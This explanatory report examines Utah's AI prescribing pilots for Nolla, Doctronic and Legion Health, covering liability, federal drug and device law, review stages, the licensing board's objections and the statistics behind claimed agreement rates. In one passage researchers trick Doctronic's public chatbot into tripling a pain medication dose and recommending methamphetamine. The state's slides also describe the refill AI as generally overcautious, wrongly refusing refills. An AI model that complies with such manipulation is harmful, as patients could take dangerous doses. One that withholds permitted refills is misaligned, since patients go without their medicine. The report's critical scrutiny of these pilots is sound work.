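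The office's public description of patients' remedies is more generous than Nolla's contract. The office promises that patients keep all their traditional remedies, including malpractice claims. The contract confirms that people who are "physically harmed" can sue under laws the agreement does not waive, but makes an exception for matters "related to the relief granted". The difference probably matters little to Leah, who has a physical injury, and the 2024 act separately keeps in force every requirement that an agreement does not expressly waive. Still, the company's lawyers could use the exception to contest a claim.

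Leah would also have to prove malpractice, which normally means showing that the care fell below the standard of a competent practitioner and that this caused her injury. Courts have long applied that test to doctors, but they would have to decide whether to hold the software to the standard of a careful dermatologist or to some other standard. The doctor of record could argue that they followed a state-approved protocol and had no reason to open her file. Sheppard Mullin's lawyers concluded that the liability rules for AI in care decisions are "not yet fully settled."

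If Leah wins, the company or its insurer has to pay. The act makes clear that the state will not cover the loss. Before enrolling its first patient, a company must either have malpractice insurance that explicitly covers clinical risks from AI or self-insure, which means paying claims from its own funds. Patients of a self-insured company therefore depend on its finances for compensation. Nolla funded its American launch with a $4.5 million seed round. That might be enough for claims about irritated skin, but it would offer far less security if the state later allowed riskier medicines.

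If Nolla's doctors have the same protection as Doctronic's, the Division could not discipline a doctor merely for lending their name to the AI's prescription. That would be hard to reconcile with the office's statement that the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched". A clause like Doctronic's should not excuse a careless review in the first stage, though, because a doctor who reviews a case does more than lend their name.

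### The federal rule on prescriptions

Federal law also restricts who can prescribe. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, pharmacies may dispense certain medicines only on a prescription from a practitioner licensed by law to administer them, according to OurCongress' bill summary *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025). Utah cannot waive this rule, and Nolla's agreement leaves federal law in force.

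The prescriber of record therefore has a practical function, because a licensed doctor's name makes the order look to the pharmacist like an ordinary valid prescription. It is unsettled whether the order meets the federal rule when the doctor has not seen the case. Utah can argue that federal law leaves licensing to the states and that a doctor may prescribe through a protocol. A critic can reply that Congress required a practitioner's prescription, and that putting a practitioner's name on a decision made by software does not meet that requirement.

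### The FDA and medical software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software for diagnosing or treating disease. It does not license doctors or supervise how they treat patients. An AI that diagnoses and prescribes falls on both sides of this division, because it is a product that does a doctor's work.

According to Bressman, Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine and therefore falls to the states. He replied that Doctronic's system meets the definition of a device in FDA guidance. Both could be right, because a state's permission for the practice does not settle whether the product needs federal authorisation. A hospital needs licensed staff to operate an X-ray machine, for example, but the machine itself falls under federal device law.

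The argument for FDA jurisdiction looks stronger for Nolla than for a refill chatbot. Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The exemption is meant for tools that help a professional who can check their reasoning, and it excludes software that analyses medical images. Nolla's program scores photographs, and after the first stage no professional checks its choice before the pharmacy receives it.

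The FDA has not intervened so far. It declined to comment on the Doctronic pilot and said the issue fell outside its regulatory purview, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a briefing by the law firm Dinsmore. That statement was not a formal ruling, and it concerned refills. If the FDA took a different view of software that diagnoses acne, Nolla's agreement with Utah would not protect it. The Utah office says that its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's power over medicines, software and devices, and that it coordinates with federal partners.

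The FDA authorises related products, but Bressman wrote in April 2026 that it had not authorised any generative AI model. The law firm McGuireWoods reported that on 25 June the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical device software with large language models that communicate directly with patients. McGuireWoods added that state rules on the practice of medicine still apply to such tools. A company may therefore need both federal and state permission.

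Federal policy on state AI laws is a smaller threat to the pilot. In December 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to look for state AI rules that obstruct a uniform national policy and to consider challenging them. Sheppard Mullin noted that the order left states' authority over medical practice in place. The order targeted burdensome regulation, and Utah's sandbox removes requirements, so the two are fairly compatible. Polsinelli suggested that the Utah and Texas sandboxes might even serve as models of the "minimally burdensome" oversight the administration wanted.

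### H.R. 238 and the idea of licensing AI

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), a bill in Congress, would let AI count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe under federal drug law. According to the text in AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, an AI system could prescribe a drug only if a state statute authorised it to do so and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the system.

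Nolla's pilot would not automatically qualify under the bill. Utah's act lets officials make agreements about AI but does not itself name AI as a prescriber, so lawyers could dispute whether such an agreement is enough. The software would also need FDA authorisation. In this respect the bill is stricter than Utah's sandbox, though it would give AI a legal status that Utah does not.

The bill has made almost no progress. U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) records that its sponsor introduced it on 7 January 2025 and that the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. PolicySoup's bill tracker, *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), showed it still there in late July 2026, and searches up to early December found no later step. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. An earlier bill with the same operative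 text, preserved in AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2023* (2023), also lapsed.

The bill's official title describes it as "clarifying" that AI can qualify as a prescriber. Supporters of the pilots might conclude that present law already allows this, but Bressman drew the opposite conclusion, calling the law at least "unsettled". An unpassed bill is weak evidence for either reading, since it mainly shows that some members of Congress thought the law needed changing.

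A different proposal would license the companies that operate clinical AI. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for state legislators, has posted a draft *Clinical AI Services Act* that would create a new class of health care provider for these companies. They would start with a provisional licence in a sandbox and could then obtain a full one.

| | Utah's agreements | H.R. 238 | ALEC's draft |
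|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | The AI has no licence, and a doctor is the prescriber of record | The AI counts as a practitioner under federal drug law | The company holds a licence as a provider |
| FDA authorisation | The agreement neither grants nor replaces it | Required | Not required for one class of licence |
| Duration | Up to three years with extensions | No time limit in the text | Provisional at first, then a full licence |
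| Stage | In use | In committee when last checked | Draft model bill |

ALEC's draft would classify autonomous clinical AI as a professional service "rather than a federally regulated commercial device". A state that adopts this classification in its own law still cannot narrow the FDA's powers under federal statute. Bressman also favours licensing AI, but with common national standards and tests before deployment. He compared the present situation with American medicine before 1910, when the Flexner Report exposed how uneven medical schools were and spurred reforms that standardised training.

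### Other states

Arizona, Delaware and Texas also have active regulatory sandboxes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, which warned that authority over clinical AI remains unsettled there too. Before AI could prescribe in those states, regulators would still have to relax their licensing rules for a particular product, and Nolla's agreement covers only Utah. Quarles reported that several state legislatures had instead responded to AI with laws meant to reserve professional licences for humans.

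## What happened in Utah's other AI prescribing pilots?

Utah let AI renew prescriptions before it let AI write new ones. Doctronic, a company with a medical chatbot, signed the first prescribing agreement in October 2025. Legion Health followed in spring 2026 with a narrower service for psychiatric medicines. In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend Doctronic, but the state refused.

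Doctors were still approving every Doctronic refill in July 2026. Searches up to early December found no sign that the company had reached its second stage, or that the state had extended its agreement when the first year ended.

### How a Doctronic refill works

Doctronic has run a free chatbot for health questions since 2023 and charges $39 for a video visit with a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published the company's proposal as part of the signed agreement. In the proposal, Doctronic wrote that all but five of Utah's counties had too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county. It also wrote that software could safely take over many prescription renewals, because clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient.

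Carl, an invented 58-year-old patient, has run out of refills for lisinopril, a common blood pressure medicine. He opens a free account, verifies his identity through an outside service and photographs his pill bottle. The software reads the label and checks that the name matches his. It then searches Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions between American doctors and pharmacies, for a more recent prescription. If Carl's doctor changed the dose last month and he photographed an old bottle, the software must pass his case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

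The chatbot next asks what the medicine is for, whether it works and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about Carl's other medicines and supplements, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. The tests matter because lisinopril can raise potassium or affect the kidneys before the patient feels anything. The proposal lists the tests under the medical history, so the AI may have only Carl's word that he had them.

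If Carl's answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days without changing the drug or dose. The pharmacist sees that the order came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. Carl can ask for a doctor at any point, and after a limited number of refills he must see a clinician, in person or by video.

The only figure found for the fee is $4 per renewal, from Techdatorom's *Utah becomes first state to pilot AI for prescription renewals* (2026). The article is a weak source because it lists pain management drugs among the exclusions, although the signed formulary includes ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib.

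### Which medicines Doctronic may renew

Doctronic's formulary has nearly 200 medicines. They range from those with little risk, such as vitamin C and melatonin, to those that need much more care, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding. The list also includes birth control pills, antidepressants, diabetes tablets and dementia medicines.

In its reply to the licensing board, the Utah Department of Commerce said the service was for "specific chronic conditions". But the formulary also includes benzonatate, a cough medicine, and a combination drug for coughs and colds. A patient who wants another month of cough medicine may need the cause of the cough diagnosed more than they need a refill.

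The state later removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which gave no reason in its public answers. Both were odd choices for a chatbot. Butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, can cause dependence, and frequent use can bring on more headaches. Flecainide treats an irregular heartbeat but can cause a more dangerous one in people with certain heart diseases, so doctors often monitor patients with an electrocardiogram. Both drugs had passed the state's review before launch, which suggests that the reviewers did not examine every drug closely enough.

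### The first 250 refills

The signed agreement sets out three stages of review by doctors. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after the pharmacy receives it. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. The proposal lists the agreement rate between doctors and the AI as a measure of success but sets no minimum rate.

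The office has since changed the rule for leaving the first stage. According to its public answers, the pilot could previously advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office must still approve the move.

This is an improvement because, under the old rule, most of the 250 cases could have involved common medicines for blood pressure and cholesterol. The AI could then have started renewing blood thinners without prior approval, even if doctors had reviewed only a few blood thinner cases. The new rule also makes the first stage much longer. The formulary sorts its medicines into at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and women's health. If the office uses those classes as its groups, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can advance. Less common groups,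 such as eye medicines, may take a long time to reach 250.

It is unclear when the stricter rule first appeared. The contract signed in October 2025 does not contain it, but *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, the law firm Hooper Lundy's account of the launch, already described a review of 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The company may have promised this review publicly before the state put it in writing.

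### From signature to launch

The directors of the Office of AI Policy and the Division of Professional Licensing signed the agreement with Doctronic on 23 and 24 October 2025. The service went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026), and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

Doctronic's twelve-month term began on the date of signing, so more than a month of it passed before the company had a patient. Nolla's term didn't begin until launch.

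The Utah Department of Commerce's announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), called Doctronic "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills" and described the platform as autonomous. It did not mention that doctors would have to approve all the early refills. American readers could therefore have got much the same wrong impression from the state as Turkish readers later got from headlines about Nolla.

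The department also promised to publish the pilot's findings. It planned to track whether patients got their refills on time and kept taking their medicine, along with safety, satisfaction, cost and the effect on the work of clinics and pharmacies.

### Legion Health's psychiatric refills

On 8 April 2026, TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported Utah's second refill agreement, which lets Legion Health's AI renew maintenance medicines for conditions such as depression and anxiety. The AI may not diagnose a patient, start treatment or change a dose.

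The state's reason was a shortage of mental health care. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, as many as 500,000 residents lack adequate access to it, and some patients may relapse simply because they cannot get a routine renewal. The department excluded controlled substances, benzodiazepines (sedatives that can cause dependence) and antipsychotics.

Legion's AI must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, pregnancy or signs of mania. These hard stops fit the dangers of the medicines. Mania is on the list because antidepressants can trigger it in people with bipolar disorder, some of whom have been diagnosed only with depression. It is difficult to detect through a chatbot because people in a manic state often feel unusually well and may report that the medicine is working.

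Legion also has stricter numerical targets than Doctronic had in its signed agreement. Doctors review the first 250 requests before the pharmacy receives anything, and their agreement with the AI must exceed 98%. They review the next 1,000 after the fact, and agreement must exceed 99%. This allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
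|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Refills of nearly 200 medicines | Refills of psychiatric medicines | First prescriptions for acne |
| Review before the pharmacy receives the order | Originally 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per medication group | 250 requests | 100 prescriptions |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98% | At least 95% |
| Full review afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | 400 prescriptions |
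| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |

Nolla's AI has the hardest task of the three but can advance after the fewest cases and with a lower agreement rate than Legion's. The lower rate is partly understandable because two careful dermatologists may choose different creams for the same face, while two psychiatrists will usually agree that a stable patient should stay on the same tablet. Nolla's short list of creams also limits the possible harm. Neither point explains why 100 cases should be enough for first prescriptions when refills need 250.

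Searches found no published results from Legion's pilot.

### The board's letter

The Medical Licensing Board learned of Doctronic only after the launch. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter, dated 20 April 2026, asking the state to suspend the programme immediately, pending further discussion. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press story, dated the letter to March.

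Eight of the signers were doctors and three were physician assistants, who also treat patients and prescribe. The Utah Medical Licensing Board wrote that each refill calls for a fresh look at the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works, and is not routine paperwork. Without that review, the board said, patients could stay on outdated or poor treatment "for months or years".

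The argument accurately describes good care, but it assumes that doctors do all this at every renewal. Doctronic claimed in its proposal that they often don't, and its chatbot has to ask about most of the things the board listed. The chatbot might ask Carl more questions than his own clinic would before renewing his lisinopril. But clinic staff who know him may notice that he has missed two appointments or that his last blood test was abnormal. The chatbot would have this information only if he mentioned it or it had access to his records.

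The members also wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every proposal before it started, and they accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to protect patients.

About a month earlier, researchers announced that they had tricked the system behind the refill bot into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). They used Doctronic's public chatbot, and Axios noted that Utah's refill service has some separate safeguards. The service also cannot change doses or supply controlled substances. The board did not mention the episode in its letter.

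### The state's reply

The next day, the directors of the two state offices refused to suspend the pilot because it was still in its first stage, with a licensed doctor approving every refill before it went to a pharmacy. In their view, the programme was therefore "already operating safely at the standard of care".

That was a good answer to the charge that patients were in immediate danger. It did not settle whether the AI should later send refills to pharmacies without prior approval, which was what made the pilot new. The directors promised that in the second stage doctors would review refills soon after the AI issued them, and in the third they would check a random sample. Doctronic would first have to show consistent safety, and the office could change or cancel the pilot.

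They also denied that the state had any financial interest in the outcome. They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and suggested many changes. So the state had consulted doctors, but not the state medical board, which regulates them. The omission is hard to explain, because Doctronic's proposal had promised to share its performance results with the board.

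Perrone reported in July that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. This is consistent with what the directors said, since outside doctors can review a proposal without supervising the pilot afterwards. It also helps explain why the licensing board was not reassured.

In a footnote, the directors objected that the members had written their letter outside a public meeting, contrary to the intent of Utah's open meetings law. The directors also invited the board to look at pilot data, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists who could review them.

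The dispute became public on 28 April, when Axios and Cabrera's *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program* (2026) reported it. Doctronic responded that it remained focused on "safe, evidence-based expansion of routine care access", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. On 13 May the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) wrote to the Office of AI Policy in support of the board. Its letter referred to AI renewal "systems" in general, although the board had asked only for Doctronic's suspension.

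### The meeting of 21 May

The board dealt with the procedural objection at its next recorded meeting. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), a state lawyer explained the open meetings law, and the members then voted unanimously to ratify the letter and enter it into the record. Two members who represent the public, Rachel MacKay and Grant Madsen, were present and told their colleagues why they had not signed the letter, but the minutes do not include their reasons.

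The discussion was less hostile to AI than the letter might suggest. William Hamilton, one of the signers, said he appreciated the use of AI but had concerns about how the state had introduced it. Craig Davis, the vice-chair, and Jonathan Olsen wanted the office to communicate with the board while reviewing and testing pilots. The chair, Alan Smith, said that a patient may leave out part of their history, on purpose or by accident, and that the AI's answer can only be as good as the information it gets. Doctors have that problem too, though they can sometimes see or feel what a patient has not mentioned.

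The members also voted unanimously to hold a joint meeting with the Office of AI Policy on how to regulate the pilots. The board's AI working group began the same year, though it is unclear whether this vote led to it. The group meets regularly with the office and gives the board the early notice it wanted.

### What the state has published about results

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* gives the fullest public account of the pilot's results, in a status report from about three months after launch. By then the office had received two monthly reports, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases where doctors disagreed with its AI and rated the risk to patients as none, minor or minor to moderate.

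These findings are reassuring but limited. Doctors were approving every refill, so they should have stopped most dangerous mistakes before a patient took anything. The absence of serious incidents is therefore better evidence that the AI is safe with doctors checking it than that it is safe alone. The disagreements are better evidence about the AI itself, but the company rated them.

The office said it had no robust evidence of benefits and had postponed most of those measurements to later stages. It had heard anecdotes about 24-hour service, support in several languages and more thorough medical histories, and some pharmacists found the service convenient. An outside security test had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely.

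The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide presentation for the board, adds that doctors agreed with the AI's recommendations as often as they agreed with each other. This is a sensible comparison, because software can't match every doctor when doctors disagree. But the slide doesn't give a percentage or the number of cases. If the doctors often disagreed with each other, the AI could meet this standard with a fairly low agreement rate.

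The system was also generally overcautious, according to the slides. This is the safer kind of error, but if the AI wrongly refuses a refill, the patient may run out of medicine, which is the problem the pilot was meant to solve.

By then the state had made or started several changes. It had arranged for third parties to check the reported data, tightened requirements on health records and continuity of care, clarified the liability terms and removed one drug from the formulary. The office's later answers name two removed drugs, so the slides probably date from before the second removal.

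While the first refill pilot was still in its opening stage, the state asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals and several models for permanent regulation. Under one model, AI would work under a doctor's supervision. Another would treat AI more like a new doctor, with an evaluation by the federal Food and Drug Administration followed by a "digital residency" under state monitoring.

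None of the public material found up to early December 2026 gives the number of patients, refills or refusals. The state should have these figures, because Doctronic's agreement requires them in every monthly report. The office must also report to the Legislature on its findings and agreements before 30 November each year, but searches did not find the 2026 report.

### Did Doctronic leave its first stage?

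Fully automated refills probably did not begin before the summer. The pilot was in its first stage on 21 April, and Perrone reported on 6 July that doctors still reviewed every refill order. The company expected to switch to them soon. Under the agreement, the system would then send refills without prior approval, and doctors would initially check each one afterwards.

Searches found no announcement of such a switch. Progress may have been slow because few people used the service, because the office was not satisfied with the results, or because the new rule of 250 prescriptions per group made the target harder to reach. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without patient numbers.

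The agreement's first year ended around 24 October 2026. Doctronic could request an extension of up to twelve months, but had to do so at least 30 days before then. The office's public answers, which already cover the pilots announced in October, give the same end month. They say the office decides whether the pilot continues, but they don't record a decision. The company was still part of the programme on 9 October, when *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) included it in an overview for hospital managers.

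No notice of an extension or closure turned up after that. If the agreement lapsed, the ordinary licensing rules apply to Doctronic again and its AI is not allowed to authorise refills. Patients might hardly notice if the company was still in its first stage and its doctors kept approving each order. Doctronic would also have had to send the state a final report by late November on any harm, complaints or legal action.

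### The package of 5 October 2026

On 5 October the state announced three new pilots, of which only Nolla's involved first prescriptions. Of the other two companies, August AI renews existing prescriptions and Expect Fitness provides physical therapy. All three pilots could eventually operate without a person reviewing each case, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026).

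The Utah Department of Commerce presented the pilots as part of a new health care branch of the state's "Pro-Human AI Initiative". Tracy Gruber, who heads Utah's health department, joined the initiative's task force, and the state announced partnerships with outside evaluators.

August AI follows the same basic rules as the two earlier refill companies, including a doctor's review of each refill during the first stage. It must also give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional on its staff. A separate agreement sets August AI's review numbers and formulary, which the state's general answers do not include.

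Expect Fitness's pilot concerns physical therapy after childbirth, as Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The AI may assess patients, screen their symptoms and give them conservative exercises, but it does not prescribe medicines. Utah classes this as a care pathway pilot, like Nolla's. The screening matters because a swollen, painful leg in the weeks after a birth can be a sign of a blood clot, and the patient needs a doctor quickly.

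Utah's two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, also signed contracts with the Office of AI Policy. They agreed to test tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). That could mean trying AI in their own clinics, checking other companies' products, or both. The office has said academic health organisations will examine the pilots' decision logs, a role that would suit University of Utah Health.

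Either health system could give the state figures that do not come from the company selling the product. But neither is a complete outsider, since the advisory group listed in the state's slides includes two University of Utah professors and a researcher from Intermountain.

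## How strong is the evidence that the AI prescribes safely?

Searches found no public study of whether Nolla's software chooses acne treatments safely. The company reportedly claims its AI agrees with clinicians in over 96% of cases, but no published data supports this figure. Doctronic's 99% figure comes from a public study of urgent care visits, not refills. The study measured whether two sets of notes agreed, not whether patients got better. For now, the best reason to expect few serious injuries in the acne pilot is that it covers only a short list of fairly mild creams.

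### Nolla's 96% figure

It is unclear whether the clinicians agreed with the AI's diagnosis, its severity score or its choice of cream. There is also no public account of how many cases Nolla used, how it selected them, who paid for the work or whether the clinicians saw the AI's answer before giving their own.

The number of cases reviewed matters a great deal. If clinicians reviewed 28 cases and disagreed once, the company could report over 96% agreement, but the true rate could be as low as about 82%. With several thousand cases, the figure would be precise, but it could still measure the wrong thing.

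Nolla's record in Norway adds less evidence than its publicity suggests. The company has advertised more than 50,000 patients treated abroad. According to General Catalyst, the investment firm that led its seed round, those patients used two apps, one that looks for skin cancer and one for acne, and the acne app had provided treatment plans for "hundreds of patients". Searches found no published results for the acne patients. Nolla's supervised American app should have produced more useful data, because clinicians can accept or change the treatments it proposes, but the company does not appear to have published those data either.

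### The registered trial

Nolla has registered a trial (NCT07470463) of a system called AIMD.1, which may or may not be the software in the acne app. The trial began on 19 March 2026, according to its public record.

The 30 participants are clinicians, not patients. According to the trial record, they take part remotely and need an active licence in dermatology, one of 11 other listed specialties or a closely related field. The list includes psychiatry and orthopaedics. If Nolla asks psychiatrists to diagnose rashes, its AI could match the average participant without being as good as a dermatologist. The comparison would be fairer if each clinician received cases from their own field.

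In the "one-shot vision" part, the AI produces a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain what an image shows. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a website that reproduces the record, the images come from public datasets. AI developers often train on public images, and a system that has already seen the test images will score higher than it would on new ones.

The other part uses simulated conversations with patients. According to the summary *One-shot image diagnosis and multi-step conversational AI for medical interviewing*, it tests whether the AI can match licensed clinicians at diagnosis. The trial's title describes this part as a test of "non-inferiority", which means the AI can do slightly worse than the clinicians and still pass. The gap must stay within a margin the researchers chose beforehand, and the test is easier to pass if that margin is wide.

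No results had turned up by early December 2026. Even a very good result would support only the AI's ability to diagnose, because the trial does not treat anyone. It cannot show whether the AI picks a suitable cream for a real patient or whether the patient's skin improves.

### Doctronic's 99% figure

Deseret News reported that Doctronic gave Utah's regulators data from 500 urgent care cases in which its AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) reports the same numbers.

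The researchers, all from Doctronic, studied 500 consecutive telehealth visits from the first week of March 2025. Each patient first typed their complaints into a chat with the AI, which wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician received this note, saw the patient by video and wrote a second note. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then compared the two notes. It classified the plans as compatible in 496 cases and the leading diagnosis as the same in 405, or 81%.

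The clinicians did not work independently of the AI, as sample notes in the paper's appendix show. In one case, a 41-year-old woman had a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache. The AI considered a viral infection most likely and recommended amoxicillin, an antibiotic, only if a test confirmed strep throat. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep and decided to treat the woman for it. Under "plan", the clinician wrote only that they had gone over the AI's plan from the intake and that the patient agreed.

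GPT-4 counted these plans as compatible, although the AI's plan called for a test before the antibiotic and the clinician had already decided to treat. That difference matters because a prescribing system has to decide whether to give the drug now. The AI's notes also tended to be long and to list tests and medicines for several possible diseases, which made them more likely to include the clinician's choice.

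A doctor reviewed the 97 cases in which GPT-4 had classified the AI's and the clinician's leading diagnoses as different. The doctor preferred the AI's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in nine. In another 36, the two had made the same diagnosis in different words, and in the remaining 17 the doctor could not decide. These results favor the AI, but they are the opinion of one doctor, who could easily tell which notes the AI had written. The doctor did not check the cases that GPT-4 had classified as matches.

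The paper's authors all own shares in Doctronic. The company's article *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* also credits researchers from the University of California San Francisco, but the paper lists only one author with a post there, and he belongs to Doctronic's research group too.

The main weakness, which Hayat and colleagues acknowledged, is that they did not follow up the patients. They wrote that their findings show "agreement, not accuracy", but Doctronic presents the result on its website under the heading "99% Accuracy".

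The larger problem for Utah is that the study did not test prescription refills. The most common diagnoses were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis. The AI did not have to decide whether a patient who had taken a blood thinner for three years should get another 90 days of it. The study is some evidence that Doctronic's AI can take a history and suggest a sensible plan, but it provides little evidence about refills and none about Nolla's software.

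### What agreement can hide

Doctors often disagree with each other, so an AI that disagrees with a doctor isn't necessarily wrong. Hayat and colleagues describe an earlier study of software from the company K Health at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. The AI and the clinicians made the same recommendations in 56.8% of 461 visits. Experts rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of cases and the clinicians' in 67.1%, so an AI that always agreed with those clinicians would have repeated their weaker decisions.

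The rate of agreement also depends heavily on how agreement is defined. The K Health study, which reported 56.8%, compared recommendations for prescriptions, tests and referrals. For the 99.2% figure, GPT-4 was used to check only whether two plans were compatible and safe. Without Nolla's definition, it is unclear which of these measures its 96% resembles.

A program can also achieve a high agreement rate while failing in all the cases that matter most. Suppose 100 people apply for acne treatment, and 96 have acne while four have rosacea. A program that diagnoses everyone with acne and always proposes a suitable acne cream would be right 96 times. The reviewing doctors would reject the other four prescriptions, and the program would pass Utah's 95% threshold without recognising any case of rosacea. To detect this, the state would need a separate agreement rate for patients who turn out not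 to have acne.

Seeing the AI's answer first can also influence the doctor reviewing it. A doctor who opens a case and finds "moderate acne, tretinoin" already filled in has to decide whether the proposal is acceptable, which is easier than starting from nothing. People tend to accept a reasonable suggestion, especially when they have many cases to get through, so two reviewers offer limited protection if both see the same proposal.

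Researchers can measure this effect. In Google's *Development and assessment of an artificial intelligence-based tool for skin condition diagnosis*, 40 primary care doctors and nurse practitioners reviewed skin cases in 2020. The researchers randomly assigned whether each clinician saw a given case with or without the AI's help, then compared the answers with those of three dermatologists. Nolla could do something similar by having one of its two doctors choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, though Utah's published rules don't require it.

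Doctors' agreement with the AI also doesn't show that patients got better. Acne creams often take two or three months to work fully, but the first stage of the pilot can end after four weeks. The doctors may therefore have approved 100 prescriptions before anyone knows whether the first patients improved. Some won't improve even if the AI chose well, because many patients don't use their creams as directed. Misbah Noshela Ghazanfar, a doctor at Bispebjerg Hospital in Copenhagen, gave this problem as a reason for studying software that selects treatments for mild and moderate acne.

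A randomised trial would give a much better answer. Half the patients would get their prescription from the AI and half from a dermatologist, and after 12 weeks doctors who didn't know who had prescribed the treatment would examine everyone's skin. This would hold the AI to a higher standard than the care most patients get, since dermatologists see only 28% of reported skin conditions, according to Managed Healthcare Executive.

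### What the pilot's numbers can prove

The pilot will produce evidence, but its first stage is small. If doctors accept 95 of 100 prescriptions, the acceptance rate over a very large number of similar patients could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. At 89%, doctors would reject about one prescription in nine. If they accepted 475 of 500, the range would narrow to about 93% to 97%.

Chance therefore has a large influence on whether a system passes:

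| True acceptance rate | Chance that doctors accept at least 95 of 100 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6% |
| 93% | 29% |
| 96% | 79% |
| 98% | 98% |

A system with a true rate of 93%, below the state's standard, would still pass more than a quarter of the time. A system with a true rate of 96%, as Nolla reportedly claims, would fail about one time in five. The state can reduce both errors by waiting for more cases before it decides.

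The rate also treats all rejections alike. Five prescriptions for a slightly irritating cream count the same as five missed diagnoses.

Utah's other condition is that the AI miss no hard stops, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many it faced. When there are no misses, a common rule of thumb estimates the highest plausible miss rate by dividing three by the number of relevant cases. If the AI correctly stopped all 500 patients who met an exclusion, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. With 100 such patients, it could be 3%. With only ten, the rule of thumb no longer works well, and the exact calculation allows a miss rate of up to 26%.

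Only patients with a listed condition can show whether the software stops the people it should. Results from a hundred adults who aren't pregnant, for example, don't show whether it stops pregnant women. Nolla must report its hard stops to the state, so the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy should be able to work out how many such patients there were, but the public cannot.

Tests on simulated patients could supply some of the missing evidence. Because the hard stops are fixed rules, Nolla can give the software thousands of invented questionnaires in which the patient reports a pregnancy and check that it blocks every one. That would be strong evidence that the rule works when the information it receives is correct.

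In the third stage, doctors have to check only at least 10% of prescriptions each month. If a month contains ten harmful prescriptions, doctors who check a random 10% will miss all ten about 35% of the time, even if they recognise every harmful prescription they see. If they recognise only half, the chance of missing all ten rises to about 60%.

Sampling is more likely to catch a fault that continues. With ten harmful prescriptions every month, the chance of missing all of them for three months is about 4%, again assuming perfect reviewers. But by then 30 patients would have received the wrong treatment. Doctors must also review every reported adverse event, which helps catch obvious reactions but not a disease that the patient still mistakes for acne. The state could make the same amount of review more useful by including cases close to the severity cut-off, where a small error changes the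 decision.

### AI in medical consultations

The most relevant study with real patients is *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). It tested AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. Many of the researchers work for Google, so the study is not independent, but its methods are considerably better than those of the Doctronic study.

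One hundred adults with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. A doctor watched each conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed to be in danger. Eight weeks after the appointment, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in the patient's record. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possibilities in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%.

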